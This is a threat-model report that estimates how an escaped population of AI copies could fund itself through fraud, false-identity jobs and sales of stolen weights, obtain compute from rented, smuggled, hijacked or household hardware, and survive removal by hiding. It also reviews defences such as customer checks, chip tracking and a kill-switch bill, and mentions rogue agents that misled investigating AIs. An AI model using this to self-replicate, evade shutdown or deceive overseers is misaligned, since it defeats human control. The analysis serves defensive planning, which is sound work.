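They argue that the parts needed for all four levels exist already. Actual results have been much more modest. They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. They also report that some models now cost as little as a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that price, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left. If each new copy cost $1,000, the birth rate would be about 3.2 per cent a week, less than the 4 per cent removal rate in the earlier example,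 so the population would shrink. This is only a rough illustration, because the earnings and the running cost come from different systems. But 10,000 such agents would publish 20 million posts a week, and each post would be unlikely to still earn 10 cents.

Agents did poorly on tests of more skilled work in 2025. Leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs such as 3D animation and architectural design. That score almost certainly understates what agents can do now, because newer models improved quickly in Palisade's replication test. Even a much higher score would not show that agents can make a profit, since an agent could complete a job and still spend more on it than it earned. Qu and colleagues say that researchers lack a good benchmark that counts both revenue and running costs.

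Getting paid is less of a problem, because cryptocurrency lets anyone open an account and move money without proving who they are, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They think its supporters have shown that AI agents can use it for payments, but not yet that it works better than the alternatives. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI and cryptocurrency, and say more research is needed to find out which of these dangers are realistic.

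The most profitable jobs for a rogue population may be remote ones held under false names. North Korea already places IT workers in foreign companies this way, and one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, according to US Justice Department cases described in MGR Online's *สหรัฐยึดคริปโต 15 ล้านดอลลาร์จากแฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือ*. At a more typical salary of $100,000, copies holding 2,000 jobs would earn $200 million a year. The copies would need human help, as the North Koreans did. Five people in the United States pleaded guilty to conspiracy for helping such workers get and keep jobs, including by lending them identities. A single group of cases affected 136 American companies.

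This income would also tend to disappear as AI improved. An employer who pays $100,000 for work that an AI is secretly doing will soon be able to buy the same work from a lawful AI company for much less, so the false identity would earn money only until employers noticed. Selling AI services openly would be harder still, because the population would compete with its own former developer and with open-weight models that customers can run themselves. Trading needs no employer or customers, and researchers have built many trading agents, but a rogue fund would start with little capital and compete with many firms that also use AI.

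### What stolen weights are worth

A rogue population could also earn money by selling itself. Xu made this argument in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021), based on interviews with Carl Shulman. In Xu's example, a company named Alpha spends $1 trillion to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The AGI, named Alice, escapes. Alice seems to have little chance of catching up with Alpha, which has between 100 and a million times its resources.

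Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, it would take 13 years to match the fund. But an employee who also knows the fund's secret trading strategies has taken something worth far more than $100 million. Alice's weights are like those strategies, because Alice could sell them to a competitor, Beta, which would otherwise have to spend a trillion dollars to catch up.

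To put a price on the weights, Xu supposes that a monopoly in Alice's services would be worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition from Beta would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. Xu gets a value of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The upper end appears to leave out the halving. With it, the sum is

$1 trillion × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion

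Either way, the weights are worth a substantial fraction of the cost of training. Grok 4's training run, for example, would cost about $700 million at the chip rent assumed earlier. Under Xu's assumptions, its weights would be worth between $35 million and $525 million when new. A single sale could therefore pay for a year of fighting at al-Shabaab's level, or for many young copies.

The main objection is that prices are falling. The slowest fall in running costs mentioned earlier was ninefold a year. If the weights lost value at that rate, they would go from $525 million to $175 million after six months and $58 million after a year. Their value might fall faster, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and nobody would pay much for a stolen model once a free one was as good.

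In support, Xu quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have justified spending half as much six months earlier on a slightly weaker one. This is a good reason to expect enormous investment in AI, and so a high price for the weights of leading models. But it also implies that rivals follow each other closely, so the buyer of a stolen model would have only months to profit from it.

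Xu acknowledges that lawsuits over pirated technology and distrust of a rogue AI could reduce Beta's earnings. A respectable company might not buy. A government that could not get a leading model any other way might pay more than any company, but it would probably also want control, which brings back the risks of relying on a patron. The population can't sell its weights many times at full price, because every buyer becomes another competitor. The argument is therefore strongest in the first weeks after an escape, when the weights are newest and the population most needs money.

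### An estimate

The following estimate covers illicit income only, and it assumes that online criminals take $40 billion a year in total. A rogue population gets one of three shares:

- **Low, 0.5 per cent.** This is $200 million, about a quarter of what all ransomware gangs collected in 2025.
- **Middle, 5 per cent.** This is $2 billion, about what North Korea stole in 2025.
- **High, 20 per cent.** This is $8 billion, a little more than North Korea stole between January and October 2026.

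Usable income is then

takings × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − launderers' share)

The low estimate of losses assumes that companies freeze 4 per cent of the money, as they did after the Bybit theft, and that launderers keep 10 per cent of the rest. The high estimate assumes that companies freeze 44 per cent, as they did after the Binance theft, and that launderers keep 40 per cent of the rest. The launderers' shares are guesses.

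| Share of illicit income | Yearly takings | Usable after heavy losses | Usable after light losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200 million | $67 million | $173 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $670 million | $1.7 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.9 billion |

At the low share, the population earns roughly as much as al-Shabaab or somewhat less. At the middle share, it earns about three to seven times Guyana's military budget, which is more than enough to pay for a sustained conflict if it can find or build a force to fight with. Even at the high share, it earns only 3 to 8 per cent of what Ukraine spent in 2025.

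The low case seems quite achievable for a population that is good at fraud and hacking and survives for a year or two. The middle case would mean matching the most successful state hackers in one of their better years. The high case would take something like the Binance theft every year, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers have strong reasons to prevent that.

The $40 billion estimate could be too low. If the true figure is three times as large, the high case with light losses rises to about $21 billion, a quarter of Ukraine's spending. AI might also expand the market by making fraud cheap enough to try on everyone, although more attacks did not bring ransomware gangs more money.

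Part of this money would go to running the copies, which took two thirds of each copy's income in the earlier example. At that rate, the middle case leaves between $220 million and $580 million a year for everything else. Running costs would take the largest share of income from scams that keep a copy talking to one victim for weeks. A large theft could be far more profitable, given how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardest test network.

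## How much computing hardware it could reach

A population of escaped AIs can turn its income into more copies only if it can get chips, and a few companies own most of the chips that run the best models.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch has since estimated the total at the end of 2025 at about 16 million. It uses company accounts, announcements and press reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. The count leaves out gaming cards, although these can run smaller models. If the stock has kept growing at close to its recent pace, it is now equivalent to 40 million H100s or more.

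By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The remaining H100-equivalents, about 4.6 million, belonged to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, xAI and buyers in China.

The sceptical case depends on the reachable fraction of the world's chips shrinking over time, and this shift towards five large owners is weak evidence that it is. The world total tripled in 2025, so the number of chips outside the five still more than doubled. The big owners also rent out much of what they have. OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on chips rented from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. How many of the big owners' chips an escaped AI could reach therefore depends on how carefully they choose and watch their customers.

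### Memory and connections

An H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip calculates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice the 10¹⁵ figure used earlier, because 8-bit numbers are shorter and quicker to process. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training and ignores differences in memory and in how fast chips move data. Those differences matter a great deal for a rogue population that would mainly run copies of itself.

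The first limit is memory, because the model's weights have to fit in it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, which is not quite enough. A technical guide from AMD shows how to run the model on a single server with eight of AMD's own chips, which have more memory. A cheap television box with 4 gigabytes could hold about half a per cent of the weights.

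A model's speed also depends on how fast the chips can read memory. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), they must read all the weights that token uses. An H100 can read more than 3,000 gigabytes a second, and a cheap television box perhaps 10. Machines that share a model must also pass unfinished results to each other, so a slow connection can leave fast chips idle.

In the 2024 debate, Wijk worked out whether an ordinary data-centre connection would be fast enough for a model much larger than today's open ones. The model in this calculation has 10 trillion parameters of one byte each, or 10 terabytes, and uses a quarter of them for any one token. It runs on 20 servers of eight H100s, which have 12.8 terabytes of memory between them. Each server holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation and sends the result on to the next. That result is a list of 32,768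 one-byte numbers, or about 32 kilobytes per token. Over a link that carries 1 gigabyte a second, the limit is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens a second

Wijk halved this to 15,000 to be realistic. The next question is whether the chips could keep up. Each parameter in use takes two calculations (a multiplication and an addition), so the work per server for one token is

2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion calculations

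At 15,000 tokens a second, that comes to 3.75 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a little under a quarter of what eight H100s can do. The arrangement works, though the connection leaves most of the chips' capacity unused. Wijk called it borderline and thought that a model with a less favourable design, or a less reliable connection, might do much worse. Greenblatt had guessed that a model compressed to 5 terabytes would fit on 8 to 12 such servers.

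If a busy copy writes 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second is enough for 300 copies, or about two per H100. This estimate is generous because agents also read many tokens, which have to travel over the same links.

The servers would have to be close together, because each token has to pass through all 20 before the copy can start on the next one. That takes very little time in a single data centre, but if the servers were in different cities, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, each copy would write only one token a second. The installation could still produce 15,000 tokens a second by running 15,000 copies at once. But each copy needs memory for the history of its task, and the 2.8 terabytes left over would give each of them only about 190 megabytes, which is probably too little for long tasks.

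Training over the same links would be much harder. In a large run, several groups of servers each hold the whole model and train on different data, then combine their corrections to the weights after every step. A server holding a twentieth of Wijk's model would have to exchange at least 500 gigabytes of corrections each time. Over a 1-gigabyte-per-second link, that takes more than eight minutes, compared with about 30 millionths of a second to pass on one token. In a run of 100,000 steps, these exchanges alone would take a year and a half.

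Training on scattered hardware is possible, because researchers have found ways to let groups of machines work separately for many steps before combining their results. But training also needs several times as much memory as inference, and the slowest machine holds up the rest. Copies that are only running don't have to wait for one another, and if one group of servers disappears, the copies elsewhere carry on. A population spread over hundreds of small sites could therefore use nearly all its chips to run its current model but very few to train a better one, which makes the compute penalty worse than a simple count of chips suggests.

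### Renting and buying

At $2 an hour, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year to rent. Suppose that the population spends two thirds of its usable income on chips, the share that running costs took in the earlier example. The income estimates then give:

- **Low income ($67 million to $173 million):** 2,500 to 6,600 H100s
- **Middle income ($670 million to $1.7 billion):** 25,000 to 65,000 H100s
- **High income ($2.7 billion to $6.9 billion):** 100,000 to 260,000 H100s

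Small rentals were easy in 2024. One participant in the debate had rented three servers of eight H100s each the week before without a know-your-customer check, but that is only 24 chips, far short of 65,000. Wijk imagined a population split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own hardware. The middle income would pay for between 160 and 400 installations of the size in Wijk's calculation, which is roughly the most that such a structure could use. Spending the high income would take well over 600 installations, and a customer base of that size would have to stay hidden from companies that compete hard for the same chips. Stricter identity rules for renting would lower all of these numbers.

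A rogue population could also buy chips through people or front companies. Smuggling into China shows that the illicit market can be large. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The buyers had a lot of money and a country where they could install the chips, so a rogue population would probably get fewer. If it could buy 1 to 10 per cent of the median estimate, it would have 1,400 to 14,000 chips.

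An H100 costs roughly $30,000 to buy, as much as 20 months of rent. No cloud company can cut off access to purchased chips, but they need a building, electricity and somebody to install them. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, which is at least 670 watts for each H100-equivalent. Wijk thought a population could hide a 160-chip installation, which would draw over 100 kilowatts, in an ordinary office building. Running 14,000 chips would take more than 9 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes use, so they would have to be spread across many places.

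### Hijacked accounts and AI services

Stealing computing power costs less than renting it, and criminals are already using AI agents to do it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a campaign that the security company Symantec discovered with a decoy AI server it set up in the summer of 2026. An agent attacked the decoy and sent it its full instructions, which allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval in a mode named after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The agent looked for badly protected AI services, stole login details and installed software that mines cryptocurrency, leaving its victims to pay for the computing power and the use of the AI models.

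Symantec thought that the agent's tools for finding more stolen keys and open services pointed to "a design meant to sustain itself", with each break-in able to pay for the next. The agent is the closest thing so far to the self-funding agents that Qu and colleagues describe. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but Symantec did not report how many attackers sent them or how many break-ins succeeded, so the size of the operation is unknown. People wrote the agent's instructions and presumably collect the profits, so it is a criminal tool rather than a rogue AI population.

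Between March and May 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity saw three campaigns in which attackers ran hacking agents on other people's unprotected model servers, according to ThreatCluster's *Attackers Exploit Exposed AI Endpoints for Offensive Operations* (2026).

An agent that hijacks an AI service gets around the memory problem, because the victim's machines already hold a working model. But the service's owner can switch off or replace that model, and the agent has not copied its own weights, if it has any, to those machines. A population of agents that depended on such services would lose access to the models they run on whenever the owners changed their keys, so it would have to find new services before then.

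A hijacked cloud account is more useful, because the thief can rent powerful chips on it and load any weights onto them. Running 1,000 H100s this way would cost the account holders $48,000 a day. If the thief could typically spend $10,000 on an account before anyone noticed (a guess), the population would need about five new accounts a day to keep 1,000 H100s running, about eight for 1,600, and about 77 for 16,000. Cloud companies look for this kind of fraud, so hijacking 77 accounts a day seems hard to keep up for long.

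Breaking directly into machines with suitable chips could be faster. In a simulator that Palisade Research built from the results of its replication tests, an agent using Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines as easy to break into as the ones in the laboratory, so Palisade treats the result as an upper limit. If each copy took one data-centre chip, 13,000 copies would occupy less than 0.1 per cent of the world's stock, but nobody knows how much of that stock an intruder could reach.

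### Household devices

Anthropic's October study tested whether a population of self-replicating AIs could do without data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expected such a population to spread slowly, taking days to double.

They tested the parts separately. For the hardware, they connected 15 unbranded Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model called Gemma 4 across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about a page of text every half hour.

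In another experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent could spread across eight virtual Android devices on Google's cloud. The agent had to move from one device to the next, transfer files and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but couldn't make good use of the help.

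However, GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the virtual devices were far too weak for it. Holding it at one byte per parameter would take at least 186 television boxes, even if nothing else used their memory. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the test devices also had no login check.

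The small models did better at setting themselves up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, which ranged from small hobby computers to data-centre chips. It also improved when each copy left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. By the fifth generation, its success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter, gives a range of 61 to 84 per cent for the later generations, so 84 is probably the best result, not the typical one. The model's weights didn't change, so a population could get better at spreading even if it had no hardware suitable for training.

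Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that he would have said the summer of 2027. Bailey pointed out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each new type of chip, and he did not think the study had shown convincingly that AI could do that work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News.

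The arithmetic is on the side of the doubters, at least for television boxes. A million of them would make about 67,000 groups of 15, and together these would produce

1,000,000 ÷ 15 × 0.39 = 26,000 tokens a second

This is about the most that the connection in Wijk's calculation could carry from 160 H100s running a model with nearly 400 times as many parameters. Anthropic thought a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold 133,000 copies. Together, they would do as much work as about 1,000 copies running at 50 tokens a second.

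Even that is optimistic, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network. Boxes in different homes would take longer to pass results to each other, and the constant traffic would make them easier to spot. A smaller model would fit on fewer boxes but might not be capable enough to be useful. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on a 4-gigabyte home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

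Spreading would also take time. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting 2 million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, but the growing number of copies would share the work. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one group of boxes would become 133,000 groups in about seven weeks.

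Home computers with gaming cards are a more serious prospect. A powerful card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and at least a sixth of an H100's calculating speed. The smaller Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's test has 27 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit on the card, though compression may make it less reliable. Hobbyists have run a 35-billion-parameter model at about 60 tokens a second on a single cheap gaming chip, roughly 150 times the speed of Anthropic's 15 boxes with a model of similar design.

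If 1 per cent of the devices in a Kimwolf-sized botnet had such a card, those 20,000 machines would provide about 3,300 H100-equivalents, or about 80 times as much computing power as 2 million television boxes. But people switch their computers off, and they are more likely to notice a computer that is working hard than a slow television box.

### How many copies this would support

The ranges below compare these sources. The range for rented chips is based on incomes from the bottom of the low estimate to the top of the middle estimate. The large model is Wijk's, with two copies per H100. The small models have about 26 or 27 billion parameters, with one copy per gaming card. All copies run at 50 tokens a second, and the shares are of the 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

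| Source of hardware | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 2,500–65,000 | 0.02–0.4% | 5,000–130,000 (large model) |
| Smuggled chips | 1,400–14,000 | 0.01–0.09% | 2,800–28,000 (large model) |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | 1,600–16,000 | 0.01–0.1% | 3,200–32,000 (large model) |
| 2,000–20,000 gaming computers | 330–3,300 | 0.002–0.02% | 2,000–20,000 (small model) |
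| 1–2 million television boxes | 20–40 | under 0.001% | 500–1,000 (small model) |

The rows can't simply be added together, because money spent on smuggled chips can't also be spent on renting hardware. Without the smuggled chips, the total is about 4,500 to 84,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.03 to 0.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.01 to 0.2 per cent of today's larger stock. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the true range could easily be wider.

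A population with the high income could rent up to 260,000 H100s, 1.6 per cent of the 2025 stock. To hold 5 per cent, the share that Wijk was careful not to claim, it would have to rent 800,000 for $14 billion a year. That is twice the most optimistic estimate of its usable income, even before other spending. On these numbers, its maximum share is low mainly because crime brings in too little money, and it would stay low even if every cloud company were careless about its customers.

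The number of copies is much less certain than the share of computing power because it depends on the model's size. Wijk's model uses 2.5 trillion parameters per token, more than three times as many as GLM-5.2 has in total. The same chips could run up to ten times as many copies of a model that used a tenth as many parameters per token. The data-centre chips in the table would then support up to 1.6 million copies, close to the 1.7 million in Ånestrand's story for mid-2027. Hardware therefore does not rule out a population of that size if the copies earn as much as the best state hackers and run on an efficient model. None of these assumptions would provide enough hardware for Karnofsky's 300 million copies.

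The lower end matters more to people who worry about small populations of AI copies. One installation of 160 H100s is a hundred-thousandth of the world's 2025 stock and costs about $2.8 million a year to rent. It would run 300 copies of a model larger than any publicly downloadable today. For comparison, 400 human specialists would be more than enough to advise a weapons programme.

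## Whether it could be removed faster than it grows

Income and hardware limit how large a rogue population could get if nobody fought it. Once people start removing copies, its size also depends on how fast they remove them.

Suppose a population starts with 1,000 copies, and each month it adds 50 per cent of the number running at the start of that month while defenders remove 30 per cent of that number. It grows to 1,200 after one month and about 8,900 after a year. If defenders remove 60 per cent instead, it shrinks to 900 after one month and about 280 after a year, roughly a thirtieth of the size it would reach at the lower removal rate.

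Even if defenders remove 60 per cent of copies a month, the population takes about five and a half years to shrink to a single copy. Steady removal also matters more than a single large raid. If defenders who were removing 30 per cent a month also wiped out nine tenths of the copies in one raid, the population would return to its old size in about 13 months.

### The price of hiding

A population can lower its removal rate by hiding, but hidden copies earn less. Suppose that each copy earns $1,300 a month, costs $800 to run and needs $1,000 to set up another, which gives the 50 per cent growth above. By turning down the most conspicuous work, the copies cut their removal rate from 60 to 20 per cent a month, while their rent stays the same. If this costs them a fifth of their income, each copy's surplus drops from $500 to $240. The population then adds 24 per cent a month and loses 20 per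 cent, so it survives. But its absolute ceiling is

M × (1 − 20/24) = M/6

where M is again the limit that income and hardware would set without any removal. If hiding costs more than 23 per cent of their income, the population dies out anyway.

A sustained attack on a state is hard to hide. Even if a population stayed quiet for years and saved money first, the removal rate would jump once it attacked, when it would most need its copies.

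Defenders may also be slow to notice a quiet population, as OpenAI was with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A population growing by 50 per cent a month would more than double during a two-month delay.

### How botnets and a ransomware gang recovered

Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes on which Anthropic based its household-device estimate, shows how hard it is to measure such a population, let alone remove it. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports between 1.36 million and 1.83 million active internet addresses a day in early December 2025, and 2.7 million distinct addresses over three days. Because a home's internet address changes often, these figures are not device counts. In January 2026, the security company Synthient estimated that the botnet had more than 2 million devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

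By then defenders had taken Kimwolf down several times, and it had come back stronger each time, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Hive Security (2026), a security blog, reports that it lost 600,000 devices and was back at 2 million within days, which would be a loss of about 30 per cent. These figures come from a single blog, and the botnet may just have reinfected the same devices.

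In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with German and Canadian police, disrupted Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than 3 million devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026). Canadian police arrested an alleged operator in May. But CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a new version that had been active since February, a month before the operation. Its developers had redesigned it so that investigators would have no company to serve with a legal order, and its control servers appeared to be in Russia.

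Other botnets recovered more slowly or lasted longer:

- **KV-botnet:** The FBI dismantled this network of hijacked routers, which Chinese state hackers used, in January 2024. By June 2026 it was back with more than 1,500 devices, according to ThreatCluster's *Resurgence of KV Botnet Linked to Chinese State Actors* (2026).
- **Sality:** This botnet had been infecting computers since 2003 when authorities in four countries disrupted it on 31 August 2026. Its machines passed orders directly to one another. U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives no count of infected machines, and a partner organisation was still working with internet providers to identify them and notify the owners.
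- **An unnamed television-box botnet:** Google and its partners dismantled this network of more than 1.3 million boxes. Experts thought the operation would probably also cut its operators off from over 10 million other devices, KrebsOnSecurity reports.

Ransomware gangs can recover quickly too. In February 2024, an international police operation seized 34 servers from LockBit, then the most active of these gangs. LockBit had a new website running within a week, although its income fell sharply that year.

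These operations mostly targeted control of a network and left the malware on its machines. This approach works less well against AI copies, which can make their own decisions and have no operator to arrest. The copies could also adapt faster than a criminal who has to rewrite a program by hand. The University of Toronto's prototype worm learned to exploit newly published flaws during a week-long experiment.

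But an AI copy is much harder to overlook than ordinary malware. A television box can relay a botnet's traffic without slowing down much, but in Anthropic's test even 15 of them together could barely run a small model. A useful copy needs a powerful chip, and the chip's owner pays for its electricity and can switch it off.

The earlier hardware estimates suggest that a population with no smuggled chips would get 92 to 96 per cent of its computing power from rented machines and hijacked cloud accounts. The companies that own this hardware could remove the copies very quickly once they knew which customers to cut off, so identifying those customers is the main problem for a population of any size.

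### Checks on customers

Know-your-customer checks are the mildest measure. They mainly stop new copies from starting, so they lower the birth rate and M more than they raise the removal rate. In principle they could cover all the rented chips, which supply 56 to 77 per cent of the population's computing power on the same estimates.

The United States has no general rule of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted.

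The department issued a narrower rule on 19 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s and that the countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

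This rule would do little against a rogue population, because it covers only customers whose owners come from certain countries, and a front company from anywhere else would fall outside it. Wijk's installation of 160 H100s also has only about a fifth of the computing power that triggers the rule. The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill that would give it authority over it.

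Checking every customer would mean more paperwork and some lost sales for cloud companies. Nearly every country with a cloud industry would also have to take part, because a few careless sellers could supply even the 65,000 H100s at the top of the middle estimate of income, which are a small part of the world's stock.

Investigating a suspicious customer can also take a long time. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling to China. It says it complies with export law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents had spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. An AI population growing by a net 20 per cent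 a month would be about nine times as large after a year.

### Tracking chips

Chip tracking would mainly help against smuggled hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

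200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away by fibre. That is precise enough to show that a chip is not in the country where it should be, but not to find the building.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill is not yet law, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

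An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is well under 1 per cent of the world's stock.

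Tracking could expose large smuggled shipments. Some contain 10,000 chips, which is most of the 14,000 smuggled chips in the highest estimate for a rogue population. But tracking would not reveal a copy on a rented chip, because the chip is where it is supposed to be. The bill also provides no way to switch off a missing chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. If the licence check worked, it could remove copies as well as locate hardware, though probably only on new chips, and chipmakers would have to build it in.

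### Seizure and defensive AI

Police can already seize hardware with a court order, but this would only work on machines they have located in countries that cooperate. Seizure is rarely necessary for rented machines because the cloud company can close the account. Hijacked machines are harder because they belong to victims who may need them. In the KV-botnet operation, a court allowed the FBI to delete the malware from American routers remotely, which did less harm than seizing the routers would have.

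Defensive AI could make the search much faster. Companies can already use it on their own networks, so its reach depends on how many pay for it. Using it to enter other people's machines without permission or a court's authorisation is a crime in most countries. Companies would also have to judge how far to trust its findings. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI systems that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. A defensive AI with the same weakness might leave copies running because it believed their explanations.

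### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order AI companies to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

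The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. After an incident such as loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take these steps. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

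A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, which is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent per day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would have to carry out the order on its own servers, and the government would get no switch of its own.

The Act could therefore reach every copy that a cooperating company runs, but no copy on somebody else's machine. It would be most useful before a full escape, or against copies inside a company that were helping escaped ones. Even there, it excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In the earlier household-device example,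 where copies doubled every three days, the population would grow 32-fold in that time.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world, or soon will. No law or treaty sets out when a government could use them for this purpose.

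#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examined three ways to do this. One is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. That system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail within about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

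Another option is to make the largest networks stop directing traffic. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but nearly all of those networks would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also set up other routes through smaller networks.

The third way is to cut physical connections. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but cutting every connection in time would be physically impossible.

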